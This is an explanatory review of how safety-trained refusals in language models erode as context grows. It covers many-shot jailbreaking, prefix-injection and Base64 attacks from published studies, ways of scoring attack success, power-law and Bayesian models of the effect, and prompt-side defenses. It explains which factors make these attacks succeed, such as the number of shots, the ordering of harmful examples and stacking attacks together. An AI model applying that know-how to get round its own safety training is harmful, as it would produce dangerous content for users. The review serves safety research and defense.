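# Erosion of safety-trained behavior in language models as context length grows

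## How safety training works and why long contexts may fall outside it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's context is all the text it can draw on at that step, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, documents the user has pasted in and the output of any tools. The context window is the maximum size of that text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta extended its model's window from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 late in pretraining. Beam, the model in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has a window of a million tokens, enough for several novels of ordinary length.

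Developers train language models in two phases. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. This gives it most of its abilities but no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and act on the values its developers intend. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta first gathered adversarial requests and safe answers for the model to imitate, then trained a separate model to score answers for safety and used those scores in reinforcement learning.

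Most safety training happens on short exchanges, and there are signs that its effects weaken in long ones. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable over long conversations. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker weakens refusals by filling the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. It is less clear whether the weakening comes from the length of the context or from its content.

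### How short the safety data are

The most detailed published figures come from SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The company pretrained its model on about 8.2 trillion tokens and fine-tuned it on about 60 billion. Some 80 million of the fine-tuning tokens (0.14%) concerned safety, or about one for every 100,000 tokens of pretraining. About 6% of the fine-tuning examples were between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens long. Safety examples of that length round to 0.00% of all fine-tuning examples, although the model's context window holds 128,000 tokens and can be extended to 256,000.

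The other bin covers everything under 32,000 tokens, but the safety examples in it were fairly short. They made up 0.92% of the examples and only 0.14% of the tokens, so on average they were about a seventh as long as the average example. These figures cover only fine-tuning, and SK Telecom also trained for safety in reinforcement learning.

Beam's numbers are similar. Safety accounted for 1.62% of the examples in the relevant fine-tuning mixture but only 0.18% of the tokens, so safety examples averaged a ninth of the mixture's average length. Question-answering over inputs of 16,000 to 200,000 tokens made up 8.56% of the tokens. In the reinforcement learning that followed, most safety tasks had a single request and a single answer. Reflection AI also added conversations with at least one harmful turn, tasks with tools, and fine-tuning examples in which the model has to recover in the last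 turn after harmful material in earlier ones. Its safety training therefore covered some of the content that a long context can hold, though the token share suggests mostly at short lengths.

Research datasets are shorter still. UltraChat and Tulu-v2, two common general-purpose fine-tuning sets, have average lengths of 568 and 1,759 tokens, according to *When Long Helps Short* (2025), while the averages for three sets built for long contexts range from 9,358 to 78,716. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), an experiment on instilling an assistant's character early, every post-training example is a single exchange cut off at 2,048 tokens.

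Developers have a decent reason to keep fine-tuning examples short. Meta found it largely impractical to have people read and annotate very long inputs, so it generated long examples with earlier versions of the model. These made up only 0.1% of the best fine-tuning mixture for Llama 3. Using only short data in the next stage, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, did not harm its long-context ability. The training recipe in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) got its best long-context results from fine-tuning on short examples alone. The open model *Instella* (2025) was fine-tuned on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, but its preference training was capped at 2,000.

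When these developers chose short training data, they checked whether the model could still find and use information in a long input. Those checks don't show whether the model would also keep refusing harmful requests in long inputs. Meta did not assume that it would, and added fine-tuning examples of safe behavior after unsafe demonstrations, specifically to counter many-shot attacks.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

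The standard account of why safety training fails predates million-token context windows. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) studied jailbreaks, modified versions of a forbidden request that get an on-topic answer from a model trained to refuse it. They proposed two causes of these failures and used each to design attacks.

Wei and colleagues called the first of these competing objectives. A deployed model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set the first two against the third. Suppose a user makes a harmful request and adds that the answer must begin with "Absolutely! Here's". The added instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. In pretraining text, a refusal would be very unlikely after that opening, so the model continues into the harmful answer. An attack of this kind got harmful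 answers from GPT-4 on seven of 32 harmful requests. When Wei and colleagues replaced the opening with "Hello!", the number fell to two. These counts are small, but a second attack gave a similar result. Rules that forbade apologies and words such as "cannot" produced eight harmful answers, while the reversed rules produced none.

Mismatched generalization is the other cause. Pretraining covers a far larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so a model gains abilities in areas where it hasn't been taught to refuse. *Jailbroken* gives the example of Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned the encoding in pretraining and could follow instructions written in it. It gave harmful answers to one of 32 requests in plain English, but to eleven when the requests and answers were in Base64. Claude v1.3 went from none to twelve.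 Another attack of this kind left the harmful request as written but placed it among many random ones. It drew 14 harmful answers from GPT-4 and 15 from Claude, more than Base64 did.

Wei and colleagues did not test long contexts, but both ideas apply to them. A longer context window is a new ability, and if safety training stays at a few thousand tokens, each extension adds lengths at which the model is capable but has not been trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not close such gaps and might widen them, since GPT-4 could follow Base64 instructions and GPT-3.5 could not. Competing objectives also matter because a refusal is an unlikely continuation after fifty turns in which the assistant has complied. An opening such as "Absolutely! Here's" has a similar effect, but fifty turns supply more text that favors compliance.

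The two explanations imply different fixes. If the cause is mismatch, longer and more varied safety examples should solve the problem. If the cause is competition, those examples may help without removing the competition, because the tendency toward plausible continuation comes from the training objective itself.

Mismatch may explain failures on long contexts less well than it explains failures on Base64. Base64 looks like nothing in a safety dataset, whereas a plain English request at the end of a long report looks much like the same request on its own. If the ability to answer questions carries over from training on short inputs to long ones, refusal may too. One reply is that an input can be unfamiliar as a whole even when each part is familiar. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests this by combining attacks that a model withstands individually, on the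 hypothesis that the combination falls outside what safety training covered.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *LongSafety*. They fine-tuned two models on a mixture of short safety examples and long general-purpose ones. If safety carried over to long contexts by itself, this mixture should have been enough, but it brought only limited gains on their test of long-context safety. Training on safety examples that averaged 40,900 tokens did better. To rule out the possibility that these examples helped only because their questions were more relevant, they also trained on the same questions and answers without the long contexts, which again did worse than the full version. The result favors some kind of mismatch, but the control removed length and content together, so it doesn't separate their effects. The contexts were harmless in themselves in five of the eight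 kinds of task, though often made up of documents retrieved to suit the question, and were partly or wholly harmful in the other three.

### Trained behavior and rules in the prompt

A model computes the probability of its next token, *P*(next token | *x*, *θ*), from the context *x* and the weights *θ*, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Trained behaviors are encoded in *θ*. An in-context rule, such as an operator's policy against giving medical advice or a user's order to an agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools over many steps) to leave a certain file alone, is part of *x* instead.

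Developers can turn the second kind into the first. For Llama 2, Meta put a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a request, collected the safer answers that resulted, and fine-tuned the model on those answers with the line removed. Reflection AI did something similar with an entire safety policy. One model generated reasoning and answers with the policy in its context, and a judge discarded the bad answers. A second model rewrote the reasoning to remove recitations of the policy. Reflection AI then trained Beam on the result without the policy in context.

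The difference between trained behavior and rules given in the context matters for long contexts because text can be removed. When an agent's history outgrows its window, software may replace the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. The model can then no longer see any rule that the summary leaves out. In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) attribute roughly 90% of the compaction failures they examined to omissions. A summary can't delete a trained refusal, but the context can still override it, since the output depends on both *x* and *θ*. In that case the model has failed to act on something it still has, whereas an agent that breaks a deleted rule no longer has the rule. A study that reports "safety declined over 200 steps" could be describing either failure unless it says which kind of behavior it measured.

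### What grows along with length

Compare a harmful request sent alone with the same request sent at the end of a three-hour conversation. At least five things have changed:

- the number of tokens in the context;
- the number of turns, that is, of switches between user and assistant;
- the number of examples of the assistant's own past behavior, which the model may imitate;
- the distance between the request and any instructions at the top of the prompt;
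- the amount of other content that competes with the request for the model's attention, some of it perhaps harmful or on the same subject.

If the model refuses the first request and answers the second, any of the five factors could be responsible, or two of them acting together. If each factor is either low or high, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the comparison tests only two of them, all low and all high. Repeating it with more requests or more models makes the difference more certain but doesn't show which factors caused it.

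Separating the causes requires experiments that try to vary one factor at a time. Researchers can lengthen the prompt with filler text while keeping the turns and examples the same. Filler placed between the instructions and the request also moves them further apart, but placing it before both avoids this. They can also hold the total length fixed and vary the number of turns, or keep the number of examples fixed and make each one longer.

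Tests labeled "long context" differ widely on these points. Meta used two for Llama 3. One gave the model a long document and asked harmful questions related to it, and the other gave it a long run of unsafe exchanges followed by an unrelated request. A model could easily pass one and fail the other. For *LongSafety* (2025), a benchmark that shares its name with the dataset of Huang and colleagues, workers collected long texts on sensitive subjects and wrote 1,543 instructions to match them, so the benchmark never tests length without related content. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and concluded that a model's safety training does not fully transfer to agents. But agents have tools, memory and freedom to act as well as a long history, so the gap may not be due to length alone.

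### Refusal rate and attack success rate

The two most common measures are the refusal rate, which is the share of requests that the model declines, and the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. On the same set of harmful requests, the two rates would add up to 100% if every response were either a refusal or a harmful answer, but long contexts produce many responses that are neither. Models get worse at ordinary tasks as the context grows, even when all the relevant information is still present, and Chen and colleagues cite reported drops in accuracy of 14% to 85%.

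Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in a short context, refuses 80 and answers 20. Suppose it then receives the same requests in a very long context and is just as willing to help with harm, but half the time it loses track of the request and writes something irrelevant.

| | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 80 | 40 |
| Harmful answers | 20 | 10 |
| Confused responses | 0 | 50 |
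| Refusal rate, counting only real refusals | 80% | 40% |
| Refusal rate, if confused responses pass for refusals | 80% | 90% |
| Attack success rate, counting only harmful answers | 20% | 10% |
| Attack success rate, if everything except a refusal counts | 20% | 60% |

Either measure can make the confused model look safer or less safe than before, depending on the scoring. Of the responses that engage with the request, 20% are harmful in both columns.

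*Jailbroken* reports a very similar case. Given harmful requests encoded in Base64, GPT-3.5 produced 3% harmful answers, 6% refusals and 91% responses that were neither, while GPT-4 produced 34% harmful answers and 66% refusals. GPT-3.5 could not read the requests, and it also failed on a harmless one in the same encoding. This is why it looks about ten times safer than GPT-4 by attack success rate but far worse by refusal rate.

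Scoring rules vary enough for this to matter. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) detects refusals by searching for words and phrases, including "unable", "cannot", "not able" and "Hello!", so it counts a reply that the model cannot find the question as a refusal. In several of its biology tests, Reflection AI counts only explicit statements of unwillingness as refusals and excludes wrong, incomplete or truncated output. Wei and colleagues read the responses themselves and put unclear ones in a third category. Huang and colleagues use multiple-choice questions whose options distinguish models that misunderstood the task or missed the relevant passage from models that noticed the danger but still gave an unsafe response.

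Even with a third category, a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful requests. Meta therefore reports a false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, alongside the rate of unsafe answers. In a study of context length, the harmless requests have to be placed in contexts as long as those used for the harmful ones. Otherwise, a model that has begun to refuse everything at 100,000 tokens will be mistaken for a careful one.

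## Experiments that fill the prompt with examples of harmful answers

Many-shot jailbreaking is the most closely measured case of a long context weakening safety training. The prompt contains a fictitious dialogue in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the real request. Each question-and-answer pair is called a shot. Researchers had already tried this method with a handful of shots, but at the start of 2023 a typical context window held only about 4,000 tokens, which left little room for more. After windows grew, Anil, Durmus and colleagues raised the number of shots to 256 in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024).

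They ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0, a model that Anthropic released in 2023. One set of tests used harmful questions in four categories. Another used yes-or-no questions meant to expose traits such as psychopathy. In the last set the questions were harmless, on subjects such as Cantonese opera, but the assistant in the examples answered them with insults. For the harmful questions, a classifier labeled each answer as either a refusal or a harmful response, and it agreed with human labels about 98% of the time. These are the percentages of harmful responses from Claude 2.0:

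| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

With only a few examples in the prompt, the model almost never gave harmful answers. At 205 examples, or nearly 70,000 tokens, the rate of harmful answers was still rising in every category. Insults took fewer examples. About eight made half of the replies insulting, and 256 raised the share above 90%. On psychopathy questions, the rate of harmful answers came close to 100% for Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B with more than 128 examples.

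A separate group within the team repeated the experiment with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 31% of them. The best earlier attack that HarmBench's creators had tried on that model had a 2% success rate.

The attack depends on a forged conversation history. In 2024 the ordinary chat pages for ChatGPT and Claude did not let users insert one, so the basic version of the attack required API access. A real conversation would also differ because a model that refuses the first harmful request leaves a refusal in its context instead of an example of compliance. The results are therefore stronger evidence about contexts designed to elicit harmful answers than about long conversations that nobody has tampered with.

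### The power law

Counting harmful answers reveals little when nearly every count is zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer, which can rise a long way before the answer ever appears in a sample. They found that it followed a simple formula:

−E[log *P*(harmful answer | *n* shots)] = *C* · *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

- *n* is the number of shots.
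- *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the harmful answer after reading those shots and the final request.
- E is the average over many requests and many selections of examples.
- The whole left side is the expected negative log-likelihood, or loss. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A lower loss means a more probable harmful answer: 2 nats correspond to a probability of *e*⁻², about 14%.
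- *C* sets the starting level. If *K* is zero, *C* is the loss after one shot.
- *α* is the exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls as shots accumulate.
- *K* is the floor that the loss approaches as the number of shots grows without limit.

If *K* is zero, each doubling of the number of shots multiplies the loss by 2^(−*α*). The loss then forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, with its height set by *C* and its slope by *α*. The formula gives an infinite loss at *n* = 0. Anil and colleagues also fitted a version that stays finite there and describes small numbers of shots better.

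The loss is summed over every token of one specific answer, so a few paragraphs can have a loss of several hundred nats even when the model is quite likely to write something equally harmful in other words. The loss therefore does not translate directly into the percentages in the table, but the formula is useful for comparing the same answers across different numbers of shots, or before and after a change in training.

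Anil and colleagues also tested harmless examples. They gave the pretrained model behind Claude 2.0 growing numbers of solved examples from six question-answering datasets unrelated to safety, covering trivia, logic and common sense. The loss on the correct answers again fell as a power law. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt change a model's behavior without changing its weights. If so, blocking it may also damage a model's ability to learn legitimate tasks from examples.

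However, two curves can have the same shape but different causes, and the shape itself is uncertain. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) compared several formulas on real models and found that most of the differences in fit were not statistically significant. The choice of formula matters little within the measured range, but a good deal when predicting the effect of prompts ten or a hundred times longer. Researchers have also proposed explanations for such curves, including one in which the examples act like temporary training.

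### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues measured the curve at successive points during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and during reinforcement learning. In both cases *C* rose, meaning that a harmful answer became less likely when the prompt held few examples. But *α*, which reflects how responsive the model is to harmful examples, stayed nearly the same. Each doubling of the number of examples still cut the loss by about the same proportion.

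An illustrative calculation shows what follows. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and *K* is zero, and safety training doubles *C* from 8 to 16.

| Shots | Loss with *C* = 8 | Probability | Loss with *C* = 16 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 nats | 0.03% | 16 nats | 0.00001% |
| 4 | 4 nats | 1.8% | 8 nats | 0.03% |
| 16 | 2 nats | 14% | 4 nats | 1.8% |
| 64 | 1 nat | 37% | 2 nats | 14% |
| 256 | 0.5 nats | 61% | 1 nat | 37% |

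Training delays the failure without removing it, because the loss still falls to 2 nats, at 64 shots instead of 16. A test with a single example would miss this, since the harmful answer there has become about 3,000 times less likely. If training instead cut the exponent *α* to 0.25 and left *C* at 8, reaching 2 nats would take 256 shots, and with *α* at zero the examples would have no effect. Raising the floor *K* to 3 nats would also work, since the probability of the harmful answer could then never pass 5%. Anil and colleagues saw no significant change in *K* during training either.

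The length of the delay depends on the exponent. The number of shots needed to bring the loss down to a level *L* is (*C*/*L*)^(1/*α*), so doubling *C* multiplies it by 2^(1/*α*), which is 4 when *α* is 0.5 but 1,024 when *α* is 0.1. Since every context window is finite, a large enough delay would push the failure past the end of the window. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a deployed model, but they worry that attackers can counteract the delay. When they combined the examples with another known jailbreak, harmful answers became more likely at every length, so fewer shots were needed.

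Reinforcement learning can change how sharply a model concentrates its probability on its most likely answers, which might explain the higher *C*. Adjusting for this on Claude 2.0 moved the curve only slightly compared with the rise during training.

General safety training contains few prompts of this kind, so the researchers next trained a model on the attack itself. They fine-tuned it to give harmless answers after up to ten shots, some harmful and some not, and then tested it with up to 30. After about a billion tokens of this training, *C* had risen again and *α* had hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts, with a smaller version of Claude 2.0, gave the same result. Anthropic wrote in its summary, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), that this kind of fine-tuning "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

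After fine-tuning, the model still became more likely to behave badly as the prompt included more examples of an assistant behaving badly. More examples of good behavior no longer made it more likely to behave well, because it already did so without them.

This is good evidence that training on short examples does not protect a model in longer prompts, but weaker evidence that no training can. The training prompts contained at most ten shots, so the model was never trained to refuse after a hundred. If the cause is the mismatch that Wei and colleagues described, longer training examples might work. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that its mitigation effectively neutralized even 256-shot attacks.

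Outside tests of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in Meta's paper, are less encouraging. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* compared the model before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns it into an assistant. The tuning lowered the initial probability of unsafe behavior, but enough examples in the prompt still brought it out, much as Anil and colleagues had found for Claude. Meta's published results for many-shot attacks were for its 405-billion-parameter model, so the mitigation may have worked better on that model.

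### Separating the examples from the length

Each extra shot adds tokens, turns and another example of compliance, so a curve of harmful answers against the number of shots can't separate their effects.

Anil and colleagues kept the final requests in the deception category and changed the subject of the examples. The attack failed when all the examples came from the discrimination category, but when they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with deception examples. Both prompts were long and repeatedly showed an assistant complying with harmful requests, so length and repeated compliance were not enough without varied examples. For final requests in the other categories, leaving out examples on the matching subject usually weakened the attack, but adding more examples still made it stronger.

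In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) mixed examples of an assistant answering harmful questions with examples of one answering harmless questions. They limited each example to 2,000 characters to keep the lengths similar. They used between 4 and 128 examples in total, varied the harmful share from none to all, and put 1,404 harmful requests to four open models.

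For a given total number of turns, compliance in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B generally rose with the share of earlier questions that were harmful, and the effect was large. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, stayed resistant throughout. If prompt length or the number of turns alone caused the failure, the share of harmful questions would make no difference. Dai and Patel counted every response other than a refusal as compliance, including any confused ones, but confusion from length alone should not depend so strongly on whether the earlier questions were harmful.

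Dai and Patel next kept the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones in front, which lengthened the prompt and added more turns in which the assistant complied. Llama and Gemma refused harmful requests more often with these longer prompts. For Gemma, going from no harmless examples to 31 roughly halved the estimated odds of complying with a harmful request. The harmless examples had no detectable effect on OLMo and made GPT-OSS-20B very slightly more likely to comply. Dai and Patel suggest that for Llama and Gemma, ordinary helpful answers reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant.

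Whether harmless examples make a model more willing to answer harmful requests depends on its training. Dai and Patel could examine OLMo at earlier stages because its developers publish intermediate versions. After supervised fine-tuning alone, harmless examples did make the model more willing, adding to the effect of the harmful examples. They no longer did so after the next stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Harmless examples could still add to the effect of harmful ones in other models whose training has not separated willingness to help from willingness to help with harm.

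The order of the examples also mattered. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, the three susceptible models complied most when the harmful ones came last, just before the request. Moving them to the beginning lowered compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Both prompts contained the same examples, so length can't explain the difference.

In these experiments, length seems to matter mainly because a longer prompt can hold more examples. They don't rule out a separate effect of length, since 128 short examples fill only part of a modern context window. Other experiments test for that effect directly by adding irrelevant text to a harmful request.

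### Larger models

Anil and colleagues compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that the larger ones needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. The larger models' exponents were higher, so they learned faster from the prompt. This is awkward for safety because the ability that helps a large model learn new tasks from examples also helps it pick up harmful patterns faster.

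The effect of model size varies by task. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues fit performance on two harmless datasets with a formula in which size changed only the constant, not the exponent. The same formula did not fit performance on the psychopathy questions.

Size also seems to matter less than training when the models come from different developers. GPT-OSS-20B resisted the examples that moved the larger Gemma 4 31B and OLMo 3.1 32B, and it resisted them far better than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A small model can also look safer because it fails to follow the attack, as happened with GPT-3.5 and Base64. *JailMeter* (2026), a re-evaluation of published jailbreaks, found the same pattern with complicated prompts. This probably affects many-shot results less, because plain examples are easier to follow than complicated instructions.

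### Changing the prompt instead of the model

A developer can also change the prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tested two such defenses on Claude 2.0, using prompts with 205 examples of harmful answers. The attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defense. Putting 20 examples of refusals at the front of the prompt lowered that rate only to 54%, while adding a short warning both at the front and after the final question lowered it to 2%.

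The paper's main text describes these as results for deception, but its appendix describes a test on 256 questions from all the harm categories. The starting figure fits the appendix better, since the four categories in the earlier table average 59% at 205 shots and deception alone reached 73%. The drop is very large either way. Anil and colleagues left the warning's drawbacks for future work, and these could be considerable if it also makes the model refuse legitimate requests.

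The two defenses may have performed differently more because of their position in the prompt than because one used a warning and the other used examples. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one example of a refusal at different positions in many-shot prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. The attack success rate on HarmBench was 63.5% without the refusal, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end, after the request. One refusal at the end was therefore more effective than the 20 that Anil and colleagues had put at the front, although the models differed. This result also fits Dai and Patel's finding that the examples nearest the request have the most influence.

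Chen, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the added example had side effects. Llama refused 9.2% of one set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests with the example and 9.0% without it, and its scores on two tests of long-context ability fell by less than half a point. Neither check covered a harmless request that follows a hundred harmful examples.

Both defenses work without changing the model's weights. A reminder of a few sentences restores most refusals after tens of thousands of tokens of contrary examples, so the examples had overridden the trained behavior without removing it.

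### Newer models

Plain many-shot prompts now do much less to the leading models than they did to Claude 2.0. In the tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to about 10% of HarmBench requests after 32 shots. Two other models received up to 256 shots, and their rates rose with the number of examples but reached only 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Small open models remained much more vulnerable, with peaks of 63.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 39.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. (The paper is inconsistent about how many shots these two peaks took.)

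The improvement is part of a wider trend. *JailMeter* ran 11 published jailbreaks against 12 Llama and GPT models and found lower success rates on the newer ones, especially within the same family. But resistance to one form of attack does not always carry over to others. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to about 10% of requests when the prompt contained plain examples, but to 46% of the same requests when the attacker led up to them gradually over several turns.

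Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, found that plain harmful examples no longer had any effect on GPT-5.4, though examples in other formats still did. But they put only about six plain examples in the prompt, and Claude 2.0 had also refused almost everything at that number. Their result therefore doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would respond after several hundred.

Some evidence suggests that the number of harmful examples still matters. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) studied models that read both text and images, and found that attacks on several of them succeeded more often as the number of harmful examples grew. GPT-5.4 may follow the same kind of curve as Claude 2.0 but need many more examples before attacks begin to succeed, in which case a test with a few plain examples would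 not detect the problem.

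## The theory that examples in the prompt act like temporary training

A many-shot prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but by the end of it the model answers harmful requests much as if it had been fine-tuned to comply. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes two main theories of how models learn from examples in a prompt. One is that the model infers its task from the examples. The other is that its computation imitates gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training. Researchers have used both theories to explain many-shot jailbreaking. Under either one, the effect should depend on what the examples contain and not on how much space they take up.

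### Examples as evidence

Suppose a model has learned two patterns for dialogues that contain harmful requests, one in which the assistant complies and one in which it refuses. The model starts with some weight on each pattern, called the prior. An example of compliance in the prompt is more probable under the compliant pattern, so by Bayes' rule it shifts weight toward that pattern. Safety training lowers the prior on the compliant pattern, but examples of compliance in the prompt raise that pattern's weight again.

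In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues derived a formula for this process. With two patterns, the probability of a harmful answer after *n* examples is

[*ρ* · *P*₁^(*sn*+1) + (1 − *ρ*) · *P*₀^(*sn*+1)] / [*ρ* · *P*₁^(*sn*) + (1 − *ρ*) · *P*₀^(*sn*)]

- *ρ* is the prior weight of the compliant pattern.
- *P*₁ is the probability of a harmful answer under the compliant pattern.
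- *P*₀ is the probability of a harmful answer under the refusing pattern.
- *s* sets how much evidence each example carries.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. Each example multiplies the odds of the compliant pattern by (*P*₁/*P*₀)^*s*.

For example, let *P*₁ be 0.8 and *P*₀ be 0.008, so that a harmful answer is 100 times as probable under the compliant pattern. Let *s* be 0.15. Each example then doubles the odds of the compliant pattern, since 100^0.15 is almost exactly 2. Suppose safety training has cut that pattern's weight from 10% to 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. One example makes the odds 2 to 999, a weight of 0.2%. Ten examples multiply the starting odds of 1 to 999 by 1,024, which makes them about even.

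| Examples | Compliant pattern's weight, before safety training | Chance of a harmful answer | Compliant pattern's weight, after safety training | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 78% | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 99% | 79% | 51% | 41% |
| 15 | almost 100% | 80% | 97% | 78% |

In this illustration, the attacker needs about seven extra examples to overcome safety training. Cutting the prior by another factor of 100 would require about seven more. The chance of a harmful answer still rises to the same 80%, because training lowered the prior on the compliant pattern without changing the pattern itself.

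Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had already proved a general result of this kind. They treated a model's output as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. If the two parts differ enough and the bad part has any weight above zero, some prompt will make the model behave almost exactly like the bad part. The prompt consists of sentences typical of the bad part, each of which adds at least a minimum amount of evidence on average. If that amount is 1 nat per sentence and the starting weight is one in a million, about 14 sentences make the two parts equally likely. Longer prompts are more dangerous in this proof because they contain more such sentences, so it gives no reason to expect the same effect from a long prompt on an unrelated subject such as gardening.

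Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, put the idea in terms of characters. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training shifts weight toward one of them, a helpful assistant. On this account, a many-shot jailbreak works by supplying "overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests".

### Does safety training change only the prior?

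If safety training changes only the prior, a long enough run of examples will always undo it. Arora and colleagues first tested this on small models trained from scratch on text from five artificial sources. They fine-tuned each model on one source, then tried to bring back the others with examples in the prompt. A little fine-tuning mostly changed the prior. With more fine-tuning, the models also gave lower probability to text from the other sources when the prompt contained examples of it, so the training had weakened the unwanted patterns themselves. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened.

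For real models, they concluded from a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning that tuning changes only the prior. Their fitted values for harmful requests don't fully support this. The compliant pattern's probability of a harmful answer, *P*₁ in the formula above, fell from 0.85 to 0.39, while the evidence carried by each example, *s*, rose from 0.015 to 0.035. Instruction tuning seems to have lowered the maximum probability of a harmful answer while making the model respond faster to each example. Similarly, Wolf and colleagues saw preliminary signs that reinforcement learning made bad behavior easier to distinguish from good, which would let each sentence of a hostile prompt carry more evidence.

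These fitted values deserve some caution. For the harmful requests, Arora and colleagues scored only the probability of the opening words "Here is how", not whole answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the Bayesian formula's typical error was 19% of the average value for these requests, compared with about 2% for yes-or-no personality questions. On the small model Gemma 2B, the error for harmful requests was larger than the average value. Since other formulas fit about as well, Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

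Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found a way to test the theory by changing the prior directly. Their method, activation steering, adds a vector to a model's internal activations to push it toward or away from a trait. If steering changes the prior and examples supply evidence, the two should add up:

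log odds of the trait = *b* + *a* · *m* + *γ* · *N*^(1 − *d*)

Here *b* is the log of the prior odds, *m* is the strength of the steering, and *a* sets the steering's effect. *N* is the number of examples, *γ* sets how much evidence they provide, and *d* discounts later examples.

They tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. Steering shifted the learning curve left or right, as the formula predicts. On data left out of the fitting, predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the trait more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. This is better evidence than a good fit to a single curve, because the theory correctly predicted how steering and examples in the prompt would combine.

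The discount *d* weakens the result a little. A strict Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would give each the same weight, so *d* would be zero. Bigelow and colleagues added the discount because real models learn more slowly than a strict Bayesian would. The discount also makes safety training look more useful. Without steering, the number of examples needed to reach even odds is (−*b*/*γ*)^(1/(1 − *d*)). Doubling the distance of *b* from zero doubles that number when *d* is zero but quadruples it when *d* is 0.5.

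The effect of example order is harder for the Bayesian account to explain. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applies the standard formula to safety prompts, multiplying the prior by the likelihood of each example. The product is the same in any order, so the formula predicts that order has no effect. Yet in Dai and Patel's tests, the same harmful examples had much more influence when they came just before the request. A Bayesian model could give recent examples more weight, but that would be a further assumption.

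### Examples as changes to the weights

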